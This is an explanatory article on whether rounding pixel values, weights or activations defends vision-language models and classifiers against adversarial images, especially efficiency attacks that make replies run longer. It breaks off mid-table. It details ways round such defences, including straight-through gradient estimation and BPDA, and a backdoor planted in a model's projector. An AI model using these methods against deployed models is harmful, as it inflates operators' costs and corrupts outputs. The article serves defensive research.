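# Quantization as a defence against adversarial images, and whether it stops efficiency attacks on vision-language models

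## Attack images, the cost of an answer, and what "quantization" means

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and a piece of text, such as "Describe this image", and produces text in reply. It generates the reply one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word, and every token uses computing time and electricity. In an efficiency attack, the attacker changes the image slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the reply runs much longer and whoever operates the model pays for the extra tokens. Quantization, the rounding of numbers to a smaller set of allowed values, would need very little computation as a defence. If the attacker's change is tiny, coarse rounding may erase it.

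It is unclear whether this works on VLMs, because two tests had conflicting results. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *VLMInferSlow*, applied quantization against their own attack, saw almost no change in the length of the replies and called the defence ineffective. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoPatch*, tried it against a different attack on a different model and found that it removed more than half of the added length but still left a lot. Part of the difficulty is that engineers use "quantization" for several operations on different parts of the system, and a result about one may not apply to the others.

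### How a VLM produces an answer

Most current VLMs join two networks, an image encoder and a language model. The encoder cuts the picture into small square patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that summarises it. A connecting module called the projector then converts those vectors into the format the language model uses for words. The converted vectors, called "visual tokens", enter the language model alongside the tokens of the prompt. Their number depends on the model's design. *An Image Is Worth Ten Thousand Words* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) lists 32 for BLIP-2 and 576 for LLaVA-1.5.

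The language model then works in two phases. During prefill, it processes all the input tokens in a single pass. During decoding, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, selects one (under "greedy" decoding, always the most probable) and appends it to the sequence. It then repeats these steps, so each new token needs its own pass through the network. The loop stops when the model selects the end-of-sequence token, which marks the end of the reply, or when the reply reaches a maximum length set by the operator.

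That maximum caps the damage, but operators cannot easily set it low because harmless answers vary so much in length. Wang and colleagues cite two captions from MS-COCO, a standard collection of photographs, one with 5 tokens and the other with 43. Operators therefore usually set a generous limit, and an attack that delays the end-of-sequence token can lengthen the answer until it reaches that limit.

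### What an answer costs

Zhan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not*, timed five VLMs on small machines and found that a straight-line formula fits well:

$$t \approx \alpha_p N_{\text{in}} + \alpha_d N_{\text{out}} + \beta$$

Here $N_{\text{in}}$ and $N_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of input and output tokens, $\alpha_p$ and $\alpha_d$ are the times per input and output token, and $\beta$ is a fixed overhead. For InternVL3-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, running on a laptop graphics card, the fitted values are 0.28 ms per input token, 3.14 ms per output token and 178 ms of overhead. Across the five models, an output token took 11 to 39 times as long as an input token. Output tokens take longer because each decoding step fetches all of the model's parameters from memory to produce one token, whereas prefill fetches them once for the whole input. Power draw varied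 by less than 5% with the input, so energy, which is power multiplied by time, is also approximately linear in the two token counts.

For a given image size and prompt the input part stays put, and the formula collapses to a fixed cost plus a cost per token:

$$E = E_{\text{fixed}} + e \, N_{\text{out}}$$

In *From Single-Shot QA to Continuous Perception*, Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026) fitted this form to nine VLMs on Nvidia's Jetson boards, small computers for robots and similar devices. For Qwen3-VL-8B, they obtained 33.7 joules for processing the input and 2.22 joules per output token, so a 100-token answer uses 33.7 + 222 = 255.7 joules. If an attack doubles the answer to 200 tokens, energy use rises by 87%, to 477.7 joules. Energy rises by a smaller percentage than length because the energy for processing the input stays the same. The difference is large for very short answers, where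 tripling the length from 3 tokens to 9 adds only a third to the energy.

Direct measurements agree with the formula. On another Jetson board, InternVL3-1B used 291 joules when Zhan and colleagues asked for a description (398 tokens on average) and 28 joules when they asked for one word (3 tokens). The difference is 0.67 joules per extra token, close to their fitted value of 0.68.

The fixed part is not always negligible, though. *Modality Inflation (2025)* reports a prefill energy of 95.78 joules for one model and 8.12 for another. Duan and colleagues attribute 53–82% of the energy used to produce a description to decoding, while Zhan and colleagues attribute 86–97%. Zhan and colleagues ran one request at a time, and they leave open whether decoding dominates as strongly on a server that handles many requests together, as a commercial service normally would. These differences matter less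 for the attacks at issue here, because both groups found that the content of an image had no appreciable effect on prefill time. An attacker who alters pixels without changing the image's dimensions can therefore mostly hope to raise $N_{\text{out}}$.

The standard measure of success is the length increase. If $L(x)$ is the number of tokens in the answer to the clean image $x$, and $L(x')$ the number in the answer to the attacked image $x'$, then

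$$\Delta L = \frac{L(x') - L(x)}{L(x)} \times 100\%$$

Replacing $L$ with response time or energy gives the corresponding measures, $\Delta T$ for latency and $\Delta E$ for energy. Wang and colleagues call the three measures I-length, I-latency and I-energy. Latency and energy depend on the hardware, so length is the easiest of the three to compare between laboratories.

A large percentage increase in answer length may reflect a model's short normal answers more than a strong attack. Luo and colleagues attacked Qwen2-VL and raised its average answer from 158.14 tokens to 1,024, which is 6.48 times as long, or a 548% increase. They capped answers at 1,024 tokens, so no attack could have scored higher on that model. BLIP-2 averaged only 8.4 tokens on clean images, so its answer length could increase by about 12,000% under the same cap.

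The useful way to evaluate a defence is to compare the length increase with and without it. If the increase falls from 100% to 40%, the defence has removed 60% of the added tokens, but the attack still makes answers 1.4 times as long. Rounding can lengthen or shorten the answer even to a clean image, so a careful tester has to state whether the clean images also went through the defence.

### Perturbations and access

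A model receives an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, which can be scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An adversarial perturbation $\delta$ is a list of small changes to those numbers, computed to make the model misbehave. Adding it to the original image $x$ gives the attacked image $x' = x + \delta$. Researchers limit the size of $\delta$ so that the image still looks normal, and usually measure it in one of two ways. The maximum norm, $\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$, is the largest change to any single number. The $L_2$ norm, $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, is the ordinary geometric length of the list.

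Changes with the same $L_2$ norm can have very different maximum norms. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels contains 150,528 numbers. Shifting every number by 8/255, which is eight brightness steps in an ordinary 8-bit image, gives a maximum norm of 0.031 and an $L_2$ norm of about 12.2. If a change with the same $L_2$ norm is spread evenly over a patch covering 5% of the picture, each number inside the patch moves by about 36 steps. A defence that rounds pixels one by one depends on how far each pixel moves, and a bound on the $L_2$ norm, which is the kind Wang and colleagues use, does not settle that.

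Attackers also differ in what they can access. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate directly which pixel changes lengthen the answer. In the black-box setting, the attacker can only submit images and observe the output, and so has to search by trial and error. Wang and colleagues assume that a black-box service returns its text with the scores for each token, while Xing and colleagues assume that it returns only the finished answer. Luo and colleagues assume a setting between white-box and black-box, in which the attacker has the parameters of the image encoder and projector but not those of the language model.

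In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows about the defence and optimises the images with it in place. Computing the images against an undefended model and adding the defence afterwards is easier, but it makes the defence look stronger than it is because nobody has tried to get around it. The distinction is somewhat less clear for black-box attacks. If a service already rounds its inputs, an attacker who queries it receives answers to rounded images, and so optimises against the rounding even without knowing about it.

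### Wrong answers and long answers

Most adversarial research concerns correctness, as when an attacker wants a model to label a stop sign as something else. Wang and colleagues describe this as an attack on a model's integrity, and efficiency attacks as attacks on its availability. An attack that lengthens the answer can succeed even if the answer is accurate. Efficiency attacks can also leave the output length alone and increase the resources each computation uses. *QuantAttack* does this to vision models that run at low numerical precision. In the cost formula, it increases the per-step term, while the attacks on VLMs increase the number of steps.

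This difference affects how far older evidence about quantization applies to VLMs, because much of it comes from image classifiers. A classifier makes a single decision, and a defence works if it restores the right label. A VLM decides at every token whether to stop, and each decision depends on the tokens it has already produced. It is unclear whether this makes efficiency attacks easier or harder to stop. The perturbation has to prevent the end-of-sequence token from being chosen at many steps, so the attack may be fragile. But a small effect on the first few tokens might be enough to start a rambling answer that then sustains itself.

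### One rounding rule, four places to apply it

With $b$ bits a computer can distinguish $2^b$ levels. Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SPEED-Q*, give the usual rule for mapping a number $w$ to one of them:

$$q = \text{clamp}\left(\text{round}\left(\frac{w}{s} + z\right),\, 0,\, 2^b - 1\right), \qquad s = \frac{w_{\max} - w_{\min}}{2^b - 1}, \qquad z = \text{round}\left(\frac{-w_{\min}}{s}\right)$$

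The scale $s$ is the distance between neighbouring levels, the zero point $z$ lines the levels up with the original range, and "clamp" pulls anything outside the range back to its edge. To use the number again, the computer calculates $s(q - z)$. Suppose a group of values runs from −0.8 to 0.7 and $b$ is 4. There are 16 levels, $s$ is 0.1 and $z$ is 8. The value 0.234 becomes level 10, and comes back as 0.2. Pixels between 0 and 1 are the simplest case, with $z = 0$ and

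$$Q_b(x) = \frac{\text{round}\left((2^b - 1)\,x\right)}{2^b - 1}$$

Defenders and engineers apply this rule, or a similar one, at four points in a model, and the attacker faces a different obstacle at each.

| Operation | Where it acts | What the attacker's change must do to survive |
|---|---|---|
| Input quantization | Pixel values, before the model receives the image | Carry enough pixels over a rounding threshold |
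| Weight quantization | The model's stored parameters | Work on a slightly different model; the image arrives intact |
| Activation quantization | Intermediate values, while the model runs | Shift those values far enough to land on other levels |
| Vector quantization | Whole feature vectors inside the model | Bring a vector closer to a different codebook entry |

Only input quantization acts on the perturbation directly. At 3 bits, adjacent levels are about 36 brightness steps apart. That gap is several times the 8-step change in the example above, but no larger than the change inside the 5% patch.

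Weight quantization, by contrast, leaves the image unchanged. It can hinder an attacker who computed the image on the full-precision model, because the rounded model responds a little differently, but an attacker who works on the rounded model from the start avoids this mismatch. Engineers mostly use weight quantization to save memory. The Qwen3-VL-8B figures above, for instance, come from a model with 4-bit weights. Rounding to too few bits makes a model perform much worse. When Guo and colleagues applied plain rounding to the language-model part of InternVL3-1B, its average score on eight benchmarks fell from 63.67 to 59.11 at 4 bits and to 4.61 at 2 bits.

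Rounding activations is closer to a filter, since a small disturbance that stays within one level disappears at that layer. But earlier layers may already have amplified it. The attacker may also be able to influence the spacing of the levels. In the common 8-bit scheme that *QuantAttack* describes, the spacing is the largest absolute value in the data divided by 127, recalculated for each input. If the largest value is 1, the levels are 0.008 apart. A single value of 60 widens the spacing to 0.47, so all the other values are rounded much more coarsely. Practical schemes handle such outliers separately at higher precision, which takes more computing resources.

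Vector quantization, a looser use of the term, replaces an entire feature vector $h$ with the nearest entry in a learned list called the codebook. If a perturbation leaves $h$ nearest to the same entry, it has no effect after this step. Despite the similar name, the "vector-wise quantization" in *QuantAttack* has no codebook. It is ordinary 8-bit rounding with a separate scale for each row of activations and each column of weights.

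In the two VLM tests, Wang and colleagues write "Quantization" and Xing and colleagues write "feature quantization", which could be mistaken for rounding inside the model. Both cite the 2017 paper on feature squeezing by Weilin Xu, David Evans and Yanjun Qi, in which the "features" being rounded are pixel values. Both groups therefore probably tested input quantization, so their disagreement has little bearing on the other three operations.

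## Rounding pixel values: feature squeezing

A pixel in an ordinary colour image can take about 16.8 million values, far more than anyone needs to recognise a picture. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, argued that this excess gives attackers more opportunities to construct adversarial images, and that a defender can remove some of these opportunities by "squeezing" the image before the model receives it. They tried bit-depth reduction, which rounds each colour channel to $b$ bits by the rule $Q_b$, and smoothing, which makes pixels more alike, most simply by replacing each with the median of its neighbourhood. A defender can run the model on the squeezed image instead of the original, or run it on both and treat a large disagreement between the outputs as a sign of an attack.

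### Classifying the rounded image

Xu and colleagues tested three image classifiers: a seven-layer network for MNIST (greyscale handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels), a DenseNet for CIFAR-10 (colour pictures in ten classes, 32 by 32 pixels) and a MobileNet for ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes, resized to 224 by 224). For each classifier, they took 100 images that it labelled correctly and attacked them with nine to eleven methods. The attacker had the model's parameters but did not know about the squeezing.

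| Dataset | Bits per channel | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on attacked images, all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8 (no rounding) | 99.43% | 13.00% |
| MNIST | 1 | 99.33% | 62.70% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 (no rounding) | 94.84% | 2.27% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 94.55% | 20.55% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 93.11% | 44.82% |
| ImageNet | 8 (no rounding) | 69.70% | 2.78% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 69.40% | 30.56% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 68.00% | 52.11% |

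Rounding lowered accuracy on clean images only slightly. It raised accuracy on attacked images considerably, but even on MNIST the classifier still got more than a third of them wrong. A 2-by-2 median filter did better on both colour datasets, with 77% accuracy on attacked images from CIFAR-10 and 68% on those from ImageNet, but it lowered accuracy on clean images by 4 to 6 points.

The averages combine very different results for different attacks. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change (in the $L_2$ norm) that produces a chosen wrong label. On ImageNet, 4-bit rounding raised accuracy from 10% to 84% against one variant of this attack and from 3% to 82% against the other. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes repeated small steps and can change every pixel value by up to a fixed amount. Against BIM, the same rounding raised accuracy from 0% to only 4%. This is surprising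 because the BIM images differed from the originals by about one brightness step per value, and 4-bit levels are 17 steps apart. If rounding removed every change smaller than that gap, BIM should have been the easiest attack to stop.

Xu and colleagues suspect that BIM's attacks survived rounding because their perturbations are larger overall. That fits the ImageNet results, where BIM had the larger $L_2$ norm, but not the CIFAR-10 results. On CIFAR-10, BIM and one Carlini–Wagner variant had almost the same $L_2$ norm (0.37 and 0.36), yet accuracy after 4-bit rounding was 29% for BIM and 84% for Carlini–Wagner. This may be because Carlini–Wagner searches for a change just large enough to cause misclassification, which a little disturbance can undo, whereas BIM uses all the perturbation it is allowed and may push the image well past that point.

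Attacks that change a few pixels by a lot survive rounding, because a pixel that the attacker has turned from black to white stays white. On MNIST, 1-bit rounding left accuracy at 0% against a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack that alters only about 5% of the pixels.

Xu and colleagues did not recommend rounding as a defence on its own. They thought its results on colour images were too weak, and they pointed out that an attacker who knew about the rounding could easily exploit it. If a model rounds to 1 bit with a cutoff of 0.5, the attacker can submit an image in which every pixel is 0.49 or 0.51. The image looks uniformly grey to a person, but rounding turns it into whatever black-and-white picture the attacker chose.

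### What rounding does to a small change

It is mostly wrong to say that rounding erases faint changes to photographs, though *Medusa* (2025), a paper on attacks on medical retrieval systems, still presents it that way. For example, at 4 bits the levels are 0, 17, 34 and so on up to 255, and the threshold between levels 85 and 102 is 93.5. If an attacker raises a pixel from 88 to 92, both values round to 85 and the change disappears. If the attacker raises a pixel from 91 to 95, the values round to 85 and 102, so a change of 4 becomes a change of 17.

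None of the papers cited contains the general calculation, which is short. Assume that pixel values lie uniformly between neighbouring levels a distance $D$ apart, and that the attacker shifts a value by $d$, where $d$ is smaller than $D$. The value crosses a threshold with probability $d/D$, and if it crosses, it moves by $D$. Hence

$$\text{mean shift} = \frac{d}{D} \cdot D = d, \qquad \text{root-mean-square shift} = \sqrt{\frac{d}{D} \cdot D^2} = \sqrt{dD}$$

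With $D = 17/255$ and $d = 4/255$, the perturbation changes about 24% of the rounded values (4 out of 17). The mean shift is still 4/255, as the attacker intended, but it is concentrated in fewer values. The root-mean-square shift therefore grows from 4/255 to about 8.2/255, which roughly doubles the perturbation's $L_2$ norm. A one-step perturbation like BIM's changes only about 6% of the rounded values, and rounding again preserves the mean shift.

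Whether the average is what matters depends on the model. Suppose its output responds linearly to small changes, that $k$ pixel values matter equally, and that they cross their thresholds independently. The attacker shifts each value in the direction that helps. After rounding, the expected effect on the output is the same as before, but it now varies by chance, and the ratio of the expected effect to its standard deviation is

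$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,d}{D-d}}$$

In the 4-bit example this ratio is $0.55\sqrt{k}$. An attack that draws on 10,000 values has an expected effect 55 times the random variation, so rounding barely disturbs it. With ten values the ratio is under 2, and the attack will often fail.

Real networks are not linear over jumps of 17 brightness steps, and neighbouring pixels are not independent. In a patch of even sky, all the pixels are nearly the same distance from a threshold, so a shift pushes either all of them across it or none. Rounding also adds error to every image, attacked or not. Under the same uniform assumption, the root-mean-square error is $D/\sqrt{12}$, or 4.9 steps at 4 bits. This error may defeat an attack that depends on precise pixel values even when the attack's average shift survives rounding, which would help to explain the good results against Carlini–Wagner.

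Rounding protects handwritten digits better than the uniform assumption predicts. Almost every MNIST pixel is close to pure black or pure white, and 1-bit rounding puts the only threshold halfway between them. As Xu and colleagues note, a shift of 0.3 (about 77 brightness steps) cannot move a pixel across the threshold if it started below 0.2 or above 0.8. Rounding to 1 bit raised accuracy from 0% to 100% against the Carlini–Wagner attack that limits the largest change to any pixel. Photographs have pixels at every brightness, so rounding them to 1 bit destroys much of the picture. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018) studied this contrast in theory and in experiments in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*. They also examined more elaborate schemes that fit the levels to the dataset, and concluded that rounding pixels is unlikely to work on anything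 but the simplest datasets. People mostly send VLMs photographs and screenshots, and the pixel values in a photograph are much closer to uniform than those in a digit.

### Comparing the original with the squeezed copy

Xu and colleagues put more weight on detection. A classifier returns a vector $p$ of probabilities, one for each class. They run it on the original image and on the squeezed copy, and add up the absolute differences:

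$$\text{score} = \|p(x) - p(x_{\text{squeezed}})\|_1$$

The score runs from 0, when the two outputs agree exactly, to 2, when the model is certain of a different class each time. If a two-class model gives (0.9, 0.1) for the original and (0.2, 0.8) for the squeezed copy, the score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. Without needing any attacked images, the defender picks a threshold that at most 5% of clean training images exceed, then rejects any image that scores above it.

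With rounding as the only squeezer, the detector caught 90% of successful attacks on MNIST (1 bit), 45% on CIFAR-10 (4 bits) and 75% on ImageNet (3 bits), using the best bit depth for each dataset. Too much rounding makes the method ineffective. At 1 bit on CIFAR-10, clean images changed so much that the threshold had to be set at 1.9997, almost the maximum, and the detector caught about 1% of attacks.

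Xu and colleagues then combined several squeezers and used the highest of their scores. The combined detector caught 98% of successful attacks on MNIST, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet, with false alarms on 4%, 5% and 8% of clean images. Smoothing accounts for most of the detection on the colour datasets, since the 2-by-2 median filter alone reached 84% on CIFAR-10 and 82% on ImageNet. A follow-up note from the same group, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), reports detection accuracies of 98.80% on MNIST and 87.50% on CIFAR-10 against Carlini–Wagner attacks, using a detector that did no rounding. Researchers still use the name loosely, and the "feature squeezing" baseline in *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) is a median filter.

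With a VLM, an operator would have to compare something else, such as the lengths of the two answers.

### Attackers who know about the rounding

All these figures come from attackers who were unaware of the defence. An attacker who knows about the rounding still faces a technical obstacle. Most white-box attacks follow a gradient, which lists how much a small increase in each pixel value would help or hurt the attack. Rounding makes the model's output change in steps as a pixel value changes. Within a step, a tiny change to the pixel has no effect, so the gradient is zero. At the edge of a step, the output jumps and the gradient does not exist. A standard attack run through the rounding therefore has no direction to follow, and it fails even if harmful images exist very close to the original. Researchers call this gradient masking, meaning that the defence hides the model's weaknesses from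 the attack without removing them.

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, used a fairly crude method to get around the rounding. They ran the Carlini–Wagner search on the model without rounding, and after every step they rounded the current image and checked whether the model misclassified it. They repeated this from several random starting points and kept the successful image with the smallest change. On MNIST, the attack succeeded on every image at 1 bit and on at least 99% at all other depths. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded on every image at 3 bits, the depth recommended in an early version of the feature-squeezing paper.

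Rounding made the attacker's task harder. At 3 bits on CIFAR-10, the average $L_2$ norm of the perturbation rose from 0.214 to 0.945. Spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in an image, this is a rise from about 1 brightness step per number to about 4. On MNIST, the norm rose from 1.38 to 3.86 at 1 bit but hardly changed at 3 bits and above. He et al. consider even the larger CIFAR-10 perturbations imperceptible. They also evaded a detector that combined 3-bit rounding with a median filter on every CIFAR-10 image they tried. The attacked images had an average detector score of 0.168, compared with 0.225 for the clean ones. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reports that standard attacks with stronger settings also evade the combined detector, with little visible distortion.

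A more systematic method came from Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. A useful rounding step has to leave the image looking much as it did, so $Q(x) \approx x$, and the attacker can pretend when computing the gradient that it changes nothing. If $f$ is the model and $\hat{x}$ the current image, then

$$\nabla_x f(Q(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=Q(\hat{x})}$$

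The attacker rounds the current image, computes the model's gradient at the rounded version, applies that gradient to the unrounded image, and repeats. Small changes accumulate in the unrounded image until one pixel after another crosses a rounding threshold. The gradient is slightly wrong each time, but good enough over many iterations. This method is called the "straight-through" estimator. Athalye and colleagues generalised it to other steps without a usable gradient by substituting a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. They called the result Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA).

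In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) tested bit-depth reduction, JPEG compression and more elaborate transformations as defences on ImageNet. They attributed the success of their strongest defences partly to the lack of a usable gradient. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA against these defences and report that they could bypass all of them, including bit-depth reduction, and that accuracy with the strongest defence fell to 0%. Their perturbations had a root-mean-square size of 0.05, or about 13 brightness steps, which is a fairly generous limit for an attacker.

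### Thermometer encoding

Buckman et al. (2018), in *Thermometer Encoding*, built rounding into the network's input format. They replaced each pixel value with a row of $l$ ones and zeros, in which position $k$ holds a one if the value exceeds $k/l$, and trained the network on these rows. With ten positions, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, like the column of a thermometer. Values between the same two adjacent multiples of $1/l$ produce the same row, so the encoding quantizes the input.

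Buckman et al. reported that their encoding raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest known white-box attack from 50.00% to 79.16%. On MNIST, accuracy rose only from 93.20% to 94.30%. The CIFAR-10 model had also undergone adversarial training, which means training a network on attacked images. Because ordinary attacks could not compute a gradient through the encoding, Buckman et al. designed a special attack for both training and testing.

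In the original results, Athalye and colleagues noticed that attack images made on a different model reduced the thermometer model's accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack reduced it only to about 80%. An attacker with access to the model should never do worse than one without it, so the white-box attack was probably failing to search properly. Athalye and colleagues also list these symptoms of masked gradients: one large step works better than many small ones, random guessing finds adversarial images that gradient-based attacks miss, or allowing larger changes to the image does not raise the success rate.

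They then replaced each on-off switch in the encoding with a gradual ramp when computing gradients. With perturbations of at most 0.031 (8 brightness steps), accuracy fell from 80% to 30%. An ordinary network with adversarial training and no thermometer encoding kept about 50%, so the encoding had made the network less robust. Without adversarial training, the thermometer network fell to 1% with the perturbation limit halved. In *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018), the attacker instead gets around the encoding by training substitute models that have gradients and using them to craft the images.

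### How the defenders replied

Xu and colleagues responded to He and colleagues in a later version of their paper. They ran the adaptive attack against their own MNIST detector, which had a threshold of 0.0029 instead of 0.3076. The attack succeeded on 68% of images when any wrong label would do, and on 44% or 24% when the attacker needed a particular one. Many of the resulting images looked obviously tampered with. When Xu and colleagues clipped the perturbations so that no pixel changed by more than 0.3, success dropped to 1% or less. An attack designed for that limit from the start might do better.

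They also suggested varying the cutoff for 1-bit rounding unpredictably around 0.5, so that the attacker cannot know which pixels will cross it. This reduced the three success rates to 17%, 16% and 8%. Optimising the attack against cutoffs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 together raised them again to 47%, 35% and 29%, with still larger distortions. Athalye and colleagues defeated other randomised defences with a stronger method, averaging the gradient over many random draws, but neither group tested it against a random cutoff. All of these success rates come from MNIST, where rounding works best, so they give little reason to expect the same protection for photographs.

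Another response to BPDA was to break its assumption that preprocessing barely changes the image. *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* (2020) proposes preprocessing whose output is deliberately far from its input, so that an attacker who treats the two as equal gets a useless gradient. Plain rounding cannot do this, because its output has to be the same picture at lower precision and therefore stays close to the original.

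### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent work on multimodal models shows broadly similar results. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) provide the cleanest comparison in *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models*. They planted a backdoor in PandaGPT's projector, which they call the connector, and then computed images that made the model produce a fixed phrase. They tested bit-depth reduction first on images computed without taking it into account, then on images computed using straight-through gradients to account for it. The middle columns of the table follow from the rounding rule and the formula $D/\sqrt{12}$.

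| Bits | Gap between levels (brightness steps) | Rounding error (root mean square) | Success, rounding ignored | Success, rounding taken into account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 | 1.2 | 98.9% | 99.0% |
| 5 | 8.2 | 2.4 | 82.0% | 98.8% |
| 4 | 17.0 | 4.9 | 0.0% | 99.0% |

Testing only one bit depth would have been misleading, because against the unmodified attack images the defence looked perfect at 4 bits and useless at 6. The attacker could change each value by up to 32 steps, nearly twice the 4-bit gap, yet rounding to 4 bits still stopped the attack until the attacker allowed for it. Here too, the size of the change relative to the gap is a poor guide to whether rounding will work. The attack had to steer the image's features towards one specific target, and the rounding error was apparently enough to throw it off. The 99% recovery may not carry over to other attacks, because this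 attacker had tampered with the model beforehand and was allowed large pixel changes.

Other attacks still work without being adapted to the defence. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) describes images that an attacker computes on one set of models and then uses against others. Bit-depth reduction lowered the attack's success rate from 42.0% to 40.3%, averaged over the eight VLMs the paper lists (the paper's own averages are slightly higher, 43.25% and 41.95%). On GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, success was marginally higher with the defence. According to the paper, the perturbations follow the meaning of the image, and rounding does not remove such changes. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) reports success rates of 98–100% under bit-depth reduction for an attack on two models that control robots. That attack is "unrestricted", meaning it does not have to keep each pixel close to its original value.

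Some current defences still use rounding as one of many techniques. *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (2026) makes 31 altered copies of each image, three of them 3-bit versions (rounded down, up and to the nearest level), and combines the features that the model computes from the copies. Its results are therefore weak evidence about the effect of rounding by itself.

Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, investigated whether any defence that discards image detail can withstand an adaptive attack. They tested image compression, not rounding, on ImageNet classifiers. With perturbations of up to 8 steps, accuracy with JPEG compression fell to 0.24%. The best learned compressor kept about 21%. Learned compressors add plausible texture to replace discarded detail, and the researchers attribute the difference to this realism. They argue that the classifier still receives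 an image resembling a natural photograph, and that the added texture masks the attacker's noise. Coarse rounding adds no texture and leaves visible bands of flat colour, so by their explanation it would perform more like JPEG.

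## Rounding weights and activations: Defensive Quantization

Lin, Gan and Han (2019) found in *Defensive Quantization* that ordinary rounding of activations made models easier to attack. They tested whether a low-precision model, which rounds numbers at every layer, would filter out some of an attacker's changes at each one.

*Defensive Quantization* tested two convolutional image classifiers, VGG-16 and a Wide ResNet, on CIFAR-10 images attacked with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). FGSM computes the gradient of the model's error once and shifts every pixel value by the full permitted amount, here 8 brightness steps, in the direction that increases the error. Rounding the activations to 5 bits hardly changed accuracy on clean images, but it lowered accuracy on attacked images by 25.3 points for VGG-16 and 9.2 points for the Wide ResNet.

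### How rounding enlarges a perturbation

To find the cause, Lin and colleagues took 128 images and recorded the activations after the first layer of the Wide ResNet, calling them $A$ for the clean image and $A'$ for the attacked one. They measured the relative difference

$$D(A, A') = \frac{\|A - A'\|_2}{\|A\|_2}$$

with and without rounding to 3 bits. Rounding reduced the difference when the perturbation was small, but increased it when the attacker could move pixels by more than 3 brightness steps. In VGG-16, the difference also grew from layer to layer, and it grew more with fewer bits. Lin and colleagues call this growth the error amplification effect. A perturbation that is tiny in the image can be large by the time it reaches the deeper layers, where rounding makes it larger still.

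The calculation for uniformly spread pixel values predicts that rounding enlarges even very small changes, so it does not fit the first part of this result. Activations are probably different because so many of them are exactly 0. These networks use the ReLU6 activation function, which replaces negative values with 0 and values above 6 with 6. At 3 bits, the levels are about 0.86 apart, so an activation of 0 has to rise by about 0.43 before it rounds to the next level. Rounding therefore removes a rise of 0.3 but enlarges a rise of 0.5 to 0.86.

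A three-layer example shows how this combines with growth. In the example, the clean activation is a whole number at every layer, the model rounds to whole numbers after each layer, and each layer multiplies the attacker's change by a fixed growth factor. The change starts at 0.3.

| After layer | Factor 2, no rounding | Factor 2, with rounding | Factor 0.8, no rounding | Factor 0.8, with rounding |
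|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 2 | 0.192 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 4 | 0.154 | 0 |

With a growth factor of 2, the change is 0.6 of a step after the first layer. Because this is more than half a step, rounding raises it to a full step, and the later layers double the enlarged change. With a factor of 0.8, the first rounding removes the change.

A change of 0.2 would have vanished at the first layer even if the layer had doubled it, because 0.4 is less than half a step. Rounding removes small changes less reliably in real networks because most nonzero activations lie between levels. An activation of 0.45 needs to rise by only 0.05 to cross the rounding threshold, so part of a tiny perturbation usually survives the first rounding and can then grow.

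### Limiting the growth

The Lipschitz constant puts a number on the worst possible growth. A function $f$ has Lipschitz constant $k$ if $k$ is the smallest number for which

$$\|f(x_1) - f(x_2)\| \leq k \, \|x_1 - x_2\|$$

holds for every pair of inputs. When layers follow one another, the constant of the whole network is at most the product of the layers' constants. Three layers with a constant of 2 can enlarge a change by a factor of up to 8, while three layers with a constant of 0.8 must shrink it to at most 0.512 of its size. For a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$, the constant in the $L_2$ norm is the largest singular value of $W$, which is the most that $W$ can stretch any vector.

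Computing singular values throughout training would take too long, so Lin and colleagues add a penalty to the usual training loss $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE} + \frac{\beta}{2} \sum_{l} \|W_l^T W_l - I\|^2$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $W^T W = I$, every singular value is 1 and the layer preserves lengths. If a layer doubles lengths in one direction and halves them in another, $W^T W$ has 4 and 0.25 on the diagonal. If the norm is the root of the summed squares, the layer's penalty before multiplying by $\beta/2$ is $3^2 + 0.75^2 \approx 9.6$. The penalty therefore discourages shrinking as well as stretching, and pushes the singular values towards 1. Lin and colleagues call this penalty combined with rounded activations Defensive Quantization (DQ).

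The penalty gives no guarantee for the rounded network because rounding has no finite Lipschitz constant. Two values on either side of a threshold can be arbitrarily close and still round to values a full step apart. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether limiting growth in the weights is enough.

### Results by bit width

Lin and colleagues trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 with activations at full precision and at 1 to 5 bits. The attacks used the straight-through estimator to compute gradients through the rounding. The table gives accuracy under FGSM with changes of 8 brightness steps. The DQ columns use $\beta = 0.001$.

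| Activation precision | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, attacked | DQ, clean | DQ, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
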